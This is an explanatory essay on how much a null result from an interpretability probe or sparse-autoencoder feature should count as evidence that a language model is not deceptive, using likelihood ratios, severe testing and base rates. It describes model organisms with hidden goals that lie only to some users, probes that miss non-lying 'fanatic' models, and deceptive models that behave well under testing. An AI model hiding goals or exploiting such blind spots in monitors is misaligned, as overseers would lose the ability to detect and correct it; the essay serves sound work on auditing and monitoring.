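# How much a null result from inspecting a safety-relevant internal feature should count

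## What is an internal feature, and what counts as finding nothing?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by computing over long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study those numbers directly, instead of judging a model only by what it writes. To check for deception, for example, they look inside the model for a signal linked to lying or to some other misaligned tendency. Finding the signal gives them a reason to investigate further, and not finding it is a null result. How much a null result should count in the model's favor, if at all, depends on how the researchers built their detection method, which texts they tested it on, and what claim about the model they want the result to support.

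### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own vector, typically thousands of numbers long, and the next layer computes on that vector. These numbers are the model's activations. Individually they rarely mean much. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat the activation vector $h$ as a sum of directions, one per concept, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present:

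$$h \approx x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Each direction $W_i$ is a feature, and $x_i$ is its strength on the current token. In the classic example, from older work on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen".

A model needs to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that they learn to represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present. One of their networks fits five features into two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. They call this superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbors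 look slightly active too. So a faint reading along a "deception" direction may come from something unrelated, and anyone using that direction as a detector has to choose a threshold for what counts as a detection.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the packing. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

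where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ toward the original $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is then one candidate feature, and a large SAE has a million of them.

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. They name a feature afterwards, by collecting texts that activate it and looking for what the texts share. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, illustrate this with a feature for watermelons. One text in their example reports that Densuke watermelons should retail for $600 each. Given a new sentence about a woman who craved watermelon during pregnancy, the SAE computes a number for that feature at each token. If the number at "watermelon" is above zero, the feature is active. They also point out that activating texts show what a feature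 responds to, but not what it fails to respond to. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might respond to all harmful requests or to an arbitrary subset of them, and the texts behind the label could look the same in both cases.

To build a probe, researchers instead start from the concept. They collect labeled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, record the model's activations, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest version is logistic regression on the activations from one layer at one token. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the labeled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1.

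### How a score becomes a verdict

Suppose someone asks a model whether it deleted a file, the model replies "No, I did not", and a probe scores the five tokens of that reply 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector fires if it uses the maximum but not if it uses the average, even though the model, the activations and the probe are the same.

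Combining token scores like this is called pooling, and published detectors do it in different ways. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, test one probe that averages over every token of the reply outside the model's reasoning. For a second probe, which they designed, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads only the token where the model answers yes or no. They choose the layer by trying many and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use six layers, spread from 30 to 90 percent of the way through the model. They often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and take the difference between the two scores. The subtraction cancels whatever the surrounding conversation adds to both.

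A null result also depends on the detector's threshold. Researchers usually set it by running the detector on texts they assume to be clean and choosing the score that only 1 percent of those texts exceed. Cooney and colleagues replicated a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025. The probe scores a text by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold from individual tokens, pooled across all the calibration texts. When Cooney and colleagues recomputed the threshold from per-text averages, the share of deceptive roleplay answers that the probe caught fell from 96 percent to 73.2 percent, so nearly a quarter of the answers went from "caught" to "nothing found."

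### Four results that all go by the name of null

*An activation of exactly zero* is the ordinary state of most SAE features on most tokens. It is a less clean null than it looks, because the ReLU outputs zero for any sum at or below zero, however far below. Tian and colleagues stress that SAE features are learned approximations of a model and not parts of it. A zero therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks the relevant information, which may be in another feature or in the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

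A null result can mean that the detector returned a score below its threshold. If the threshold is set so that only 1 percent of honest statements exceed it, a statement can score higher than 98 percent of honest statements and still count as a null result. An auditor who publishes only "did not fire" gives readers no way to distinguish that result from a score near the bottom.

One kind of null result is *no difference from a control text*. Cooney and colleagues work with model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. One of theirs holds a hidden belief that the user is female and denies knowing the user's gender. The target questions ask about gender, and the control questions have the same form but ask about things the model has no hidden belief about, such as the user's age or hair color. If a detector's scores on the two sets overlap, it has found no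 difference. The feature could still be strongly active on both sets, as would happen if it responds to the topic of secrets whether or not the answer is honest. The sample could also be too small, or the model could be lying in response to the controls as well.

*No firing across a whole set of prompts.* Complete silence over many texts is odd, even though it sounds like the most reassuring of the four results. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate should fire on about one in every hundred clean texts. If the false positives are independent, the chance of no firing over 100 clean texts is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, and over 500 it is below 1 percent. So when an inspection of thousands of texts turns up no firing at all, the most likely explanations are that the auditors used a much stricter threshold, that their texts were milder than the calibration set, or that someone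 reviewed the firings and dismissed them. A stricter threshold also misses more real cases.

### Lying, strategic deception and hidden goals

In this literature, lying means stating something the speaker believes is false. Cooney and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

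Hollinsworth and colleagues use working criteria for what a language model believes. They credit a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once they remove the pressure to say the opposite, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. Under the first criterion, a reader can tell from the transcript alone whether a statement is a lie, but under the other two this is often impossible. For example, two of their model organisms deny having the same hidden goal in transcripts with identical structure, but only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. In such cases, inspecting a model's internals could provide information that reading its output cannot.

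Strategic deception is different from lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines it as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and known falsehoods told without intent to deceive. It can include a misleading but true statement, which a lie detector would not be expected to flag because it isn't a lie.

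They borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the poker player's deception is strategic. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the correct reading would be. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarizes loan applications, in a training environment that rewards favoring certain nationalities and penalizes any explicit mention of nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might just have picked up a habit of harsher wording. They think habit is more likely, given how narrow the training environment is,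 but say the case would need investigating. If they are right, a detector of strategic deception that finds nothing is working correctly, even though the applicants still lose their loans.

With these terms in hand, take a probe that stays silent while a model says "I have no hidden goal". People may offer that silence for at least three claims:

- This statement is not a lie.
- The model did not deceive anyone in these transcripts.
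- The model has no hidden goal.

We can extend a null result from one statement to the transcripts only if the probe flags nothing the model said in them and we have some way of ruling out misleading truths. Extending it to the model itself is much harder to justify, because the model may deceive only under conditions the transcripts don't cover. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism that behaves normally for free-tier users, but when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about renting GPUs toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With its threshold set at a 2 percent false positive rate, the probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 percent of the denials to free-tier users, no more than it would flag among honest statements.

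The model uses the same weights for both groups of users. The researchers suggest that the persona active for free-tier users may not, in a sense, believe that it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. If they're right, the probe was right not to flag the denial as a lie, but an auditor who tested only the free tier and concluded that the model had no hidden goal would have been wrong.

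A goal can also go unnoticed without any change of persona. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two misaligned models. The probes detected the "Liar" 96 to 100 percent of the time across all probes and both architectures, but readings for the "Fanatic", which was not lying, stayed close to those of an honest model. Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train a model that is not aware enough of its misaligned goals to report them, even when it is being honest.

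### One case and every case

Let $D(x)$ mean "the model deceives on input $x$". The claim that a model is capable of deceiving someone in practice is existential, $\exists x\, D(x)$, so one confirmed example proves it. Detectors have false positives, so a firing doesn't confirm an example by itself, but it identifies a transcript that researchers can check.

The claim that usually matters for alignment is the universal one, $\forall x\, \neg D(x)$, where $x$ ranges over everything the model will encounter in use, including requests nobody has written yet. A detector's silence on ten thousand prompts covers only those prompts, and only as well as the detector works. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of a problem, quantifies this difference between firing and silence.

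Elhage and colleagues saw this difficulty early and proposed getting around it by listing every feature in a model. Researchers would then have what they call a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the model's computation, and could argue that certain kinds of mechanism are absent instead of reporting only that they hadn't found one. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce because it hides how many features there are and where they lie.

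A footnote in the same paper adds that, even with a complete list of features, "there is no deceptive-behavior feature" would be the wrong result to hope for. A model that represents the world has to represent bad conduct too, for example to summarize *Othello*. A more useful claim would be that such features play no part in certain specified circuits, the chains of computation that lead from features to behavior. Likewise, when a deception feature fires, it may do so only because the text is about deception.

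In 2022, alignment researchers were drawing a closely related distinction between best-case and worst-case inspection. In best-case inspection, a researcher picks a component of the model and works out what it does. In worst-case inspection, the researcher tries to determine whether some property exists anywhere in the model. A null result from a probe is a best-case finding about one direction on some texts, but people often cite it to support a worst-case claim. The gap between the two is especially wide for deception. A deceptive model might behave well during testing and misbehave only in circumstances the testers cannot create. The relevant computation might also lie in a part of the network that nobody understands, or arise from interactions between parts that each look harmless.

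These claims matter because developers can use them in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims and ties each one to test results or an explicit assumption, so a critic can see what would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. Cooney and colleagues sketch such an argument for the claim that there is less than a 5 percent probability that a model believes it has a goal of self-exfiltration, meaning copying itself out of its developer's control. Their argument relies on the detector's miss rate, measured on test models, and assumes that this rate holds in deployment. They do not expect anyone can currently make the argument with high confidence.

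## Why does silence usually say less than firing?

A search that finds nothing can be evidence that the thing sought doesn't exist. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) describes an expedition sent to dig for the fossil of a form intermediate between two species. If the expedition hasn't come back yet, or if its truck broke down on the way to the site, nobody has learned anything about the fossil. If it digs everywhere it planned to and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the form never existed, because this outcome is more likely if the form never existed than if it did. Statisticians like to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is a fair reply to someone who hasn't looked but is false if taken literally.

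When a probe runs properly on a transcript and stays silent, its silence is also evidence of honesty if the probe fires more often on deceptive transcripts than on honest ones. That evidence may be very weak, and a short calculation gives its strength.

### The two likelihood ratios

Let $D$ be the claim that the model is being deceptive in a given transcript, and $F$ the event that the detector fires on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of deception after a firing:

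$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F)}$$

Writing the same rule for "not deceptive" and dividing one equation by the other makes $P(F)$ cancel:

$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\neg D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \neg D)}$$

This is the odds form. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. The odds after the reading equal the odds before it times a likelihood ratio. For a firing, the top of that ratio is the detector's sensitivity $s$, the chance that it fires on a deceptive transcript, and the bottom is its false positive rate $f$, the chance that it fires on an honest one. For silence, put "does not fire" in place of "fires". The top becomes the miss rate, $1-s$, and the bottom becomes the specificity, $1-f$:

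$$LR_{\text{firing}} = \frac{s}{f}, \qquad LR_{\text{silence}} = \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Take a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate, and suppose for illustration that the probability of deception before inspection is 10 percent.

| Sensitivity | Firing multiplies the odds by | Probability after firing | Silence multiplies the odds by | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 91% | 0.10 | 1.1% |
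| 50% | 50 | 85% | 0.51 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 20 | 69% | 0.81 | 8.2% |

In the middle row, a firing turns odds of 1 to 9 into 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 percent. Silence turns them into roughly 0.5 to 9, or 5.3 percent.

The detector gets much worse down the table, but a firing remains alarming throughout. Even the detector that misses four in five deceptive transcripts raises the probability of deception from 10 percent to 69 percent when it fires, because it so rarely fires on honest transcripts. Its silence lowers the probability only from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. The low false positive rate that makes a firing strong evidence barely affects the weight of silence. Silence multiplies the odds of deception by the miss rate divided by 0.99, the share of honest transcripts on which the detector stays silent, so a detector that misses half of deceptive transcripts can only roughly halve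 the odds.

### The exact condition

The percentages in the table exaggerate the contrast a little. Starting from 10 percent, a probability has 90 points of room to rise and only 10 to fall. A fairer comparison sets the factor by which firing multiplies the odds against the factor by which silence divides them. Firing has the larger effect when

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-f}{1-s}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s(1-s) > f(1-f).$$

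Since specificity is $1-f$, the right-hand side is also specificity times one minus specificity. In the 50 percent row the comparison is 0.25 against 0.0099, which isn't close. The difference between the two sides factors neatly:

$$s(1-s) - f(1-f) = (s-f)(1-s-f)$$

For any useful detector, $s$ is greater than $f$, so the first bracket is positive. Firing therefore outweighs silence exactly when the second bracket is also positive, which happens when $s < 1-f$, meaning the detector's specificity is higher than its sensitivity. When specificity and sensitivity are equal, at 99 percent each for instance, firing multiplies the odds by 99 and silence divides them by 99.

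Silence is usually weaker evidence than firing because the usual threshold is set so that only 1 percent of clean texts exceed it. This fixes specificity at 99 percent before the detector is tested on any deceptive texts. Silence could then be as strong as firing only if the detector also caught 99 percent of deceptive texts.

The asymmetry between silence and firing comes from the choice of threshold, and a different threshold can reverse it. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for honest transcripts and at 2 for deceptive ones.

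| Threshold | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Firing multiplies the odds by | Silence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 37 | 1.6 |
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| −0.33 | 63% | 99% | 1.6 | 37 |

Every row uses the same probe, so the AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores above a random honest one, is always about 0.92. Silence at a threshold of −0.33 is as informative as firing at a threshold of 2.33. But at −0.33 the detector fires on 63 percent of honest transcripts, so an auditor gets this more informative silence on only 37 percent of them and has to examine the rest some other way.

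Recording only whether a score passes a threshold also discards information. With these two curves, a score of $x$ multiplies the odds of deception by $e^{2x-2}$, which is more than 1 for any score above 1. An auditor with a threshold of 2.33 would record both 2.2 and −0.5 as silence, although a score of 2.2 multiplies the odds of deception by 11 and a score of −0.5 divides them by 20. Scores between 1 and 2.33 are evidence of deception but would be recorded as null results, and 47 percent of deceptive transcripts fall in that range, against 15 percent of honest ones.

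### Weight of evidence

Multiplying odds is awkward to do in one's head, and taking logarithms turns it into addition. The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, surveyed the use of this quantity, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and thought the topic almost as important as probability itself. One common unit is the deciban, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm:

$$W = 10 \log_{10}(LR)$$

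In decibans, the three detectors in the first table give 19.5, 17.0 and 13.0 when they fire, and −10.0, −3.0 and −0.9 when they stay silent. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, which are −9.5 decibans, a firing of the 50 percent detector raises the total to about +7.4, and silence lowers it to −12.5.

Logarithms also help with probabilities near zero. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, points out that log odds preserve large differences that the probability scale compresses near 0 and 1. A fall from 10 percent to 1.1 percent takes the same 10 decibans of evidence as a fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent, though it looks much smaller.

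Good also proved a theorem about experiments with only two outcomes. It implies that if a detector's specificity exceeds its sensitivity, the average weight toward "deceptive" when the model is deceptive is larger than the average weight toward "honest" when the model is honest. This is the same condition derived above for a single reading. The 50 percent detector, for example, fires on half of deceptive transcripts, which gives +17.0 decibans, and stays silent on the other half, which gives −3.0, so the average is 7 decibans toward "deceptive". On honest transcripts it is nearly always silent, and the average is 2.8 decibans toward "honest". An auditor can therefore work out, before running this detector, that it is better suited to exposing a deceptive model than to clearing an honest one.

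### Silence has to count for something

The probability of deception before an inspection is an average of the probabilities the inspection might lead to, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

$$P(D) = P(F)\,P(D \mid F) + P(\neg F)\,P(D \mid \neg F)$$

If a firing would raise a hypothesis's probability, silence must lower it. Many writers call this conservation of expected evidence. Strevens calls it the "risk principle", meaning that a test that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

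The equation constrains the sizes of the changes as well as their directions. With a 10 percent prior, the 20 percent detector fires on 2.9 percent of transcripts and stays silent on 97.1 percent. A firing raises the probability by 59 points and silence lowers it by 1.8, and multiplying each change by its frequency gives 1.7 points in both cases. Silence from this detector is weak evidence because the detector would probably stay silent whatever the model was doing.

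People break this rule. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing in San Francisco that the lack of subversive activity on the west coast was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation." He suspected that saboteurs were waiting to launch a coordinated attack. But if the absence of sabotage made a plot more likely, then an act of sabotage would have had to make a plot less likely, and it's hard to believe Warren would have accepted that.

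An auditor would be mistaken to treat a silent probe as evidence that a model is deceptive and clever enough to evade it. The possibility of evasion lowers the probe's sensitivity, which brings the likelihood ratio of silence closer to 1 and makes silence weaker evidence of honesty. The ratio rises above 1, making silence evidence of deception, only if the probe fires less often on deceptive transcripts than on honest ones, and in that case firing would be evidence of honesty.

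### Fossils and arguments from ignorance

Logicians call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. An example is "Nobody has found a hidden goal in this model, so it doesn't have one." The conclusion follows only with another premise, that somebody would have found a hidden goal if the model had one. People rely on such premises all the time, as when they look into a small room, see no piano, and conclude that there isn't one. For a detector, the missing premise is that sensitivity equals 1, which makes the likelihood ratio of silence zero, so silence rules out a hidden goal. With a lower sensitivity the argument still has some force, which can be calculated from the formula for silence.

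In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elliott Sober defended roughly this view of the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." He starts from the law of likelihood, which holds that evidence favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable. By that law, a failed search for a fossil intermediate must be some evidence against common ancestry. Sober concludes that the saying should be read charitably, as meaning that absence of evidence is, in many interesting cases, only very *weak* evidence of absence.

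Strevens, replying to Sober, finds it odd to interpret a slogan as meaning something that contradicts it. He proposes that when statisticians say absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, they mean it isn't *objective* evidence. How much an expedition's failure to find fossils counts against the intermediate form depends on the probability of finding nothing even if the form existed. That probability depends on how the animal lived, what ate it, how often and where its remains fossilized, and whether the expedition would have dug there. Scientists will estimate these differently. They would agree that the failure counts against the form to some degree, but they have no agreed way to choose between "it probably never existed" and "we haven't looked nearly hard enough".

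Strevens argues that the unknown chances of fossilization and discovery matter less for a successful search than for a failed one, even though the chance of a find is one minus the chance of a miss. If the form never existed, the chance of finding its fossil is zero, so a find settles that it existed, however unlikely the find was. When the hypothesis is common ancestry, a find is possible under the rival hypothesis too. The chances of fossilization and discovery then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio and roughly cancel, which they don't do for a failed search.

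Similarly, a detector's silence is weaker evidence on average than its firing, and its strength depends much more on what the auditor may not know about the detector. Suppose an auditor has measured the false positive rate at 1 percent, which requires only a supply of clean text, but knows only that sensitivity is between 20 and 90 percent. A firing then provides between 13 and 19.5 decibans of evidence, and anywhere in that range the auditor knows there is a serious problem to look into. Silence provides between 0.9 and 10 decibans, so it could barely change the odds or cut them tenfold, and the auditor can't tell which from the reading alone.

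Strevens doesn't fully endorse the position he describes. Taken strictly, it implies that no amount of fruitless searching, short of searching everywhere, is scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, and he allows that this may go too far. It does seem too strong for detectors, since researchers can build deceptive models on purpose and count how many a probe catches. It is harder to tell how well those counts carry over to deception that nobody built on purpose.

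### Clinical trials that found nothing

In medicine, this mistake has had consequences for patients. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when the difference between two treatments is not statistically significant. The word implies that the trial showed there was no difference, when usually it only failed to show that there was one.

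How much a trial's null result counts depends on its power, the chance of a significant result if a difference of a stated size really exists. Power, the equivalent of a detector's sensitivity, is often low. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 non-significant trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30 percent of the trials were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in effectiveness. A similar sample from 1988 was no better.

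Their worst example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, octreotide and sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, so they had a 5 percent chance of getting a significant result if the difference they were looking for was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

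At the conventional threshold, that trial's false positive rate, the chance of a significant result when there is no difference, is 5 percent, the same as its sensitivity. The likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore 0.95 divided by 0.95, which is 1. The trial's null result was worth zero decibans, so the old saying is exactly right in this case. A significant result would also have been worth zero.

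They also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase. Only five found a significant benefit, though if the drug had done nothing, only about one should have done so by chance. Pooled, the trials showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the drug's value.

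Altman and Bland recommend asking how large an effect the data can't rule out, and reporting a confidence interval along with any p-value. They add that where public health is at stake, a lack of clear evidence may not be a good enough reason to do nothing. An auditor could likewise publish the probe's scores with a confidence interval for its sensitivity.

### Severe tests

In remarks from the 1950s collected by Mayo and Spanos (2006), Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern hypothesis testing, made a similar complaint about scientists who took a hypothesis as confirmed once a reliable test had failed to reject it. He thought this "a little rash" and wanted to check the test's power first. In his view, accepting the hypothesis was justified in the same sense as rejecting it if and only if the test had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting an appreciable error. At the usual 5 percent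 significance level, this requires sensitivity to be at least as high as specificity, and when the two are equal, silence counts as much as firing.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this idea. Mayo (2004) says that a negative result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected the error had there been one. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data are evidence for a hypothesis $H$ only if they agree with $H$ and $H$ would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test.

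For a detector with a fixed threshold, silence supports "honest" with a severity equal to the sensitivity, the chance that a deceptive transcript would have set the detector off. A firing supports "deceptive" with a severity equal to the specificity, the chance that an honest transcript would have left the detector silent. The 50 percent detector therefore tests "deceptive" at 99 percent severity and "honest" at 50 percent. Severe testing uses no prior probabilities, but it gives the same asymmetry as the Bayesian analysis under the same condition, that specificity exceeds sensitivity.

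Severity also depends on the exact claim someone infers. In an example from Mayo and Spanos, Ms. Rosy tests whether an average, such as the level of lead in blood, is above 12. A sample mean above 12.4 would count as a problem. The sample mean is 12.3, and she infers that the true average is at most 12.1. But if the true average were 12.1, a sample mean of 12.3 or lower would occur 84 percent of the time, so her claim passes with a severity of only 0.16. The same data support the claim that the average is at most 13 with a severity of 0.9997. Similarly, a silent probe might be a severe test of the claim that the model told no blatant lies here, but a very weak test of the claim that it misled nobody here.

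Mayo and Spanos also object to treating every result below the cutoff alike. A sample mean of 11.8 would have been good evidence against an average of 12.2 or more, with a severity of 0.977, even though the test's power to detect an average of 12.2 is only about 0.17. In the bell-curve example, scores of −0.5 and 2.2 would both count as silence under a threshold of 2.33, but the first supports "honest" with a severity of 99 percent and the second with a severity of 42 percent.

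### Where a Bayesian and a severe tester part

They agree on the central point, that silence counts in a model's favor only to the extent that the detector would probably have fired on a deceptive model, but they differ over what else to take into account.

One difference between Mayo's account and the Bayesian one is how they treat false alarms. Suppose two detectors both have 95 percent sensitivity, but one has a false positive rate of 1 percent and the other 80 percent. On Mayo's two-part definition, the hypothesis that the model is honest passes with the same severity whichever detector stays silent. A Bayesian would divide the odds of deception by about 20 after silence from the first detector, but only by 4 after silence from the second. In the most recent wording, Mayo requires a test that would probably have found evidence against the hypothesis "just if" it is false, which seems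 to make the false positive rate matter again.

Mayo thinks Bayesians who compare just two hypotheses can fool themselves. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favors "90 percent of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite factor. But it doesn't rule out 30 percent or 60 percent. A probe's published likelihood ratio has the same weakness if it compares honesty only with the kind of deception in the probe's test set.

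Mayo aims this objection at tests based on such ratios, not at Bayesian inference as a whole, and a Bayesian can answer it by dividing the prior among the kinds of deception that might be present. Suppose half of the 10 percent prior goes to a familiar kind that the probe catches 90 percent of the time, and half to an unfamiliar kind that it catches 10 percent of the time. Overall sensitivity is 50 percent, and silence lowers the probability of deception to 5.3 percent, as in the first table. But nine-tenths of that remaining probability belongs to the unfamiliar kind. The probability of the familiar kind has fallen from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, while that of the unfamiliar kind is still close to 5 percent.

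Mayo and Bayesians also disagree about when it matters how an auditor got a result. Suppose an auditor tries ten probes, each with 90 percent sensitivity, and reports only one that stayed silent. If the probes miss independently, at least one will be silent on a deceptive transcript 65 percent of the time, so the report has a severity of about 35 percent, not 90. A Bayesian who knows about the selection can include it in the likelihoods and reach much the same verdict. The two sides still disagree when the full record is the same and only the plan differs, for example whether the auditor had always meant to stop at that point or stopped because the results looked good. Mayo counts the plan as part of the evidence, while standard Bayesian tests give the same answer either way.

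The longest-running dispute is over prior probabilities. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier 2025) reviews it through a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it errs 5 percent of the time in each direction. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they are ill is only about 2 percent, even though the hypothesis that they are ill has passed what looks like a severe test. Colin Howson took this as proof that Mayo's approach is unsound. Peter Achinstein argued more cautiously that a severe test without a prior doesn't provide a good reason to believe the hypothesis, which is what people want.

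Mayo replies that error statisticians, like anyone else, will use a population's known disease rate when someone is drawn from it at random. She disagrees with Bayesians about a different kind of case. Isaac, a student, passes a college readiness test that has the same error rates as the medical test, but he comes from a deprived town where only one resident in a thousand is ready for college. Isaac wasn't drawn at random, and Mayo denies that the town's record should override the result of a good test of Isaac. Dethier thinks neither side's examples settle the argument, but that error probabilities do measure something people want, which is whether a belief tracks the truth. Someone who throws away a lottery ticket because more than 10,000 were sold is almost certainly right that it lost, but their belief doesn't track the truth, because they would have thrown away the winning ticket too.

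Much the same can happen with a null result. If a Bayesian starts out 90 percent confident that the model is honest, silence from the 20 percent detector raises that to about 92 percent. A severe tester would say that the claim of honesty has passed a test with a severity of 20 percent, and so has hardly been tested. These views are compatible, because the Bayesian had nearly all of that confidence before anyone ran the probe. But the Bayesian must still explain where the 90 percent came from. An AI model under audit is more like Isaac than like the randomly chosen patient, since nobody has counted how many models like it turned out to be deceptive.

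## How does the base rate change the conclusion?

The probability of a problem after a null result depends on the base rate, which is the probability before the reading. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a lie, a null result from a fairly good probe leaves a 0.03 percent chance that the transcript it read contains one. If half the transcripts contain a lie, the same result leaves a 21 percent chance.

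### When most firings are false alarms

Suppose a developer screens 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain a lie. Its probe has a sensitivity of 73 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate, the corrected figure for the probe that Cooney and colleagues replicated. The probe flags 73 of the transcripts that contain a lie and misses 27. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest transcripts, so only about 7 percent of the 1,072 flagged transcripts contain a lie.

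That percentage is the detector's positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a case has the property given that the detector fired. For sensitivity $s$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $p$,

$$PPV = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The firing is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a lie by 73. But the odds started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 14. When this probe fires, the probability of a lie exceeds 50% only if more than one transcript in 74 contains one.

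Polygraph screening has the same problem. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019), a study of an automated lie detector for border checks, cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, which concluded that even a polygraph that worked as its vendors claimed would produce too many false positives to be useful for screening a population where the thing sought is rare. Each of those false positives is a person wrongly suspected, but for an auditor of transcripts a PPV of 7 percent may be quite acceptable, since reading 1,072 transcripts to find 73 lies is much less work than reading 100,000.

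### A high value that comes from the prior

The matching figure for silence is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that a case is clean given that the detector stayed silent:

$$NPV = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{(1-f)(1-p) + (1-s)\,p}$$

In the example, the probe does not fire on 98,928 transcripts, 27 of which contain a lie, so its NPV is 99.97 percent. That is high mainly because lies are rare. A detector that never fires has an NPV of 99.9 percent, because 99,900 of the 100,000 transcripts are honest. Even a detector that fires half as often on lies as on honest transcripts, 0.5 percent against 1 percent, has an NPV that rounds to 99.9 percent.

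| Transcripts containing a lie | PPV of the probe | NPV of the probe | NPV of a detector that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 99.7% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 97.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 95% | 93.6% | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 78.6% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio of a null result is 0.27 for the probe in every row, and exactly 1 for the detector that never fires. Anyone who publishes an NPV should report this ratio beside it, so that readers can see immediately whether the detector contributed anything.

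A standard worked example in medicine has the same problem. Of 2,030 people who take a stool test for bowel cancer, 30 have the disease. The test misses 10 of them and correctly clears 1,820 of the others, so its negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.5 percent. People sometimes present this as the test's great strength, but a doctor who told all 2,030 people they were healthy, without testing anyone, would be right 98.5 percent of the time. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.37, so it cuts the odds of cancer by a little under two-thirds.

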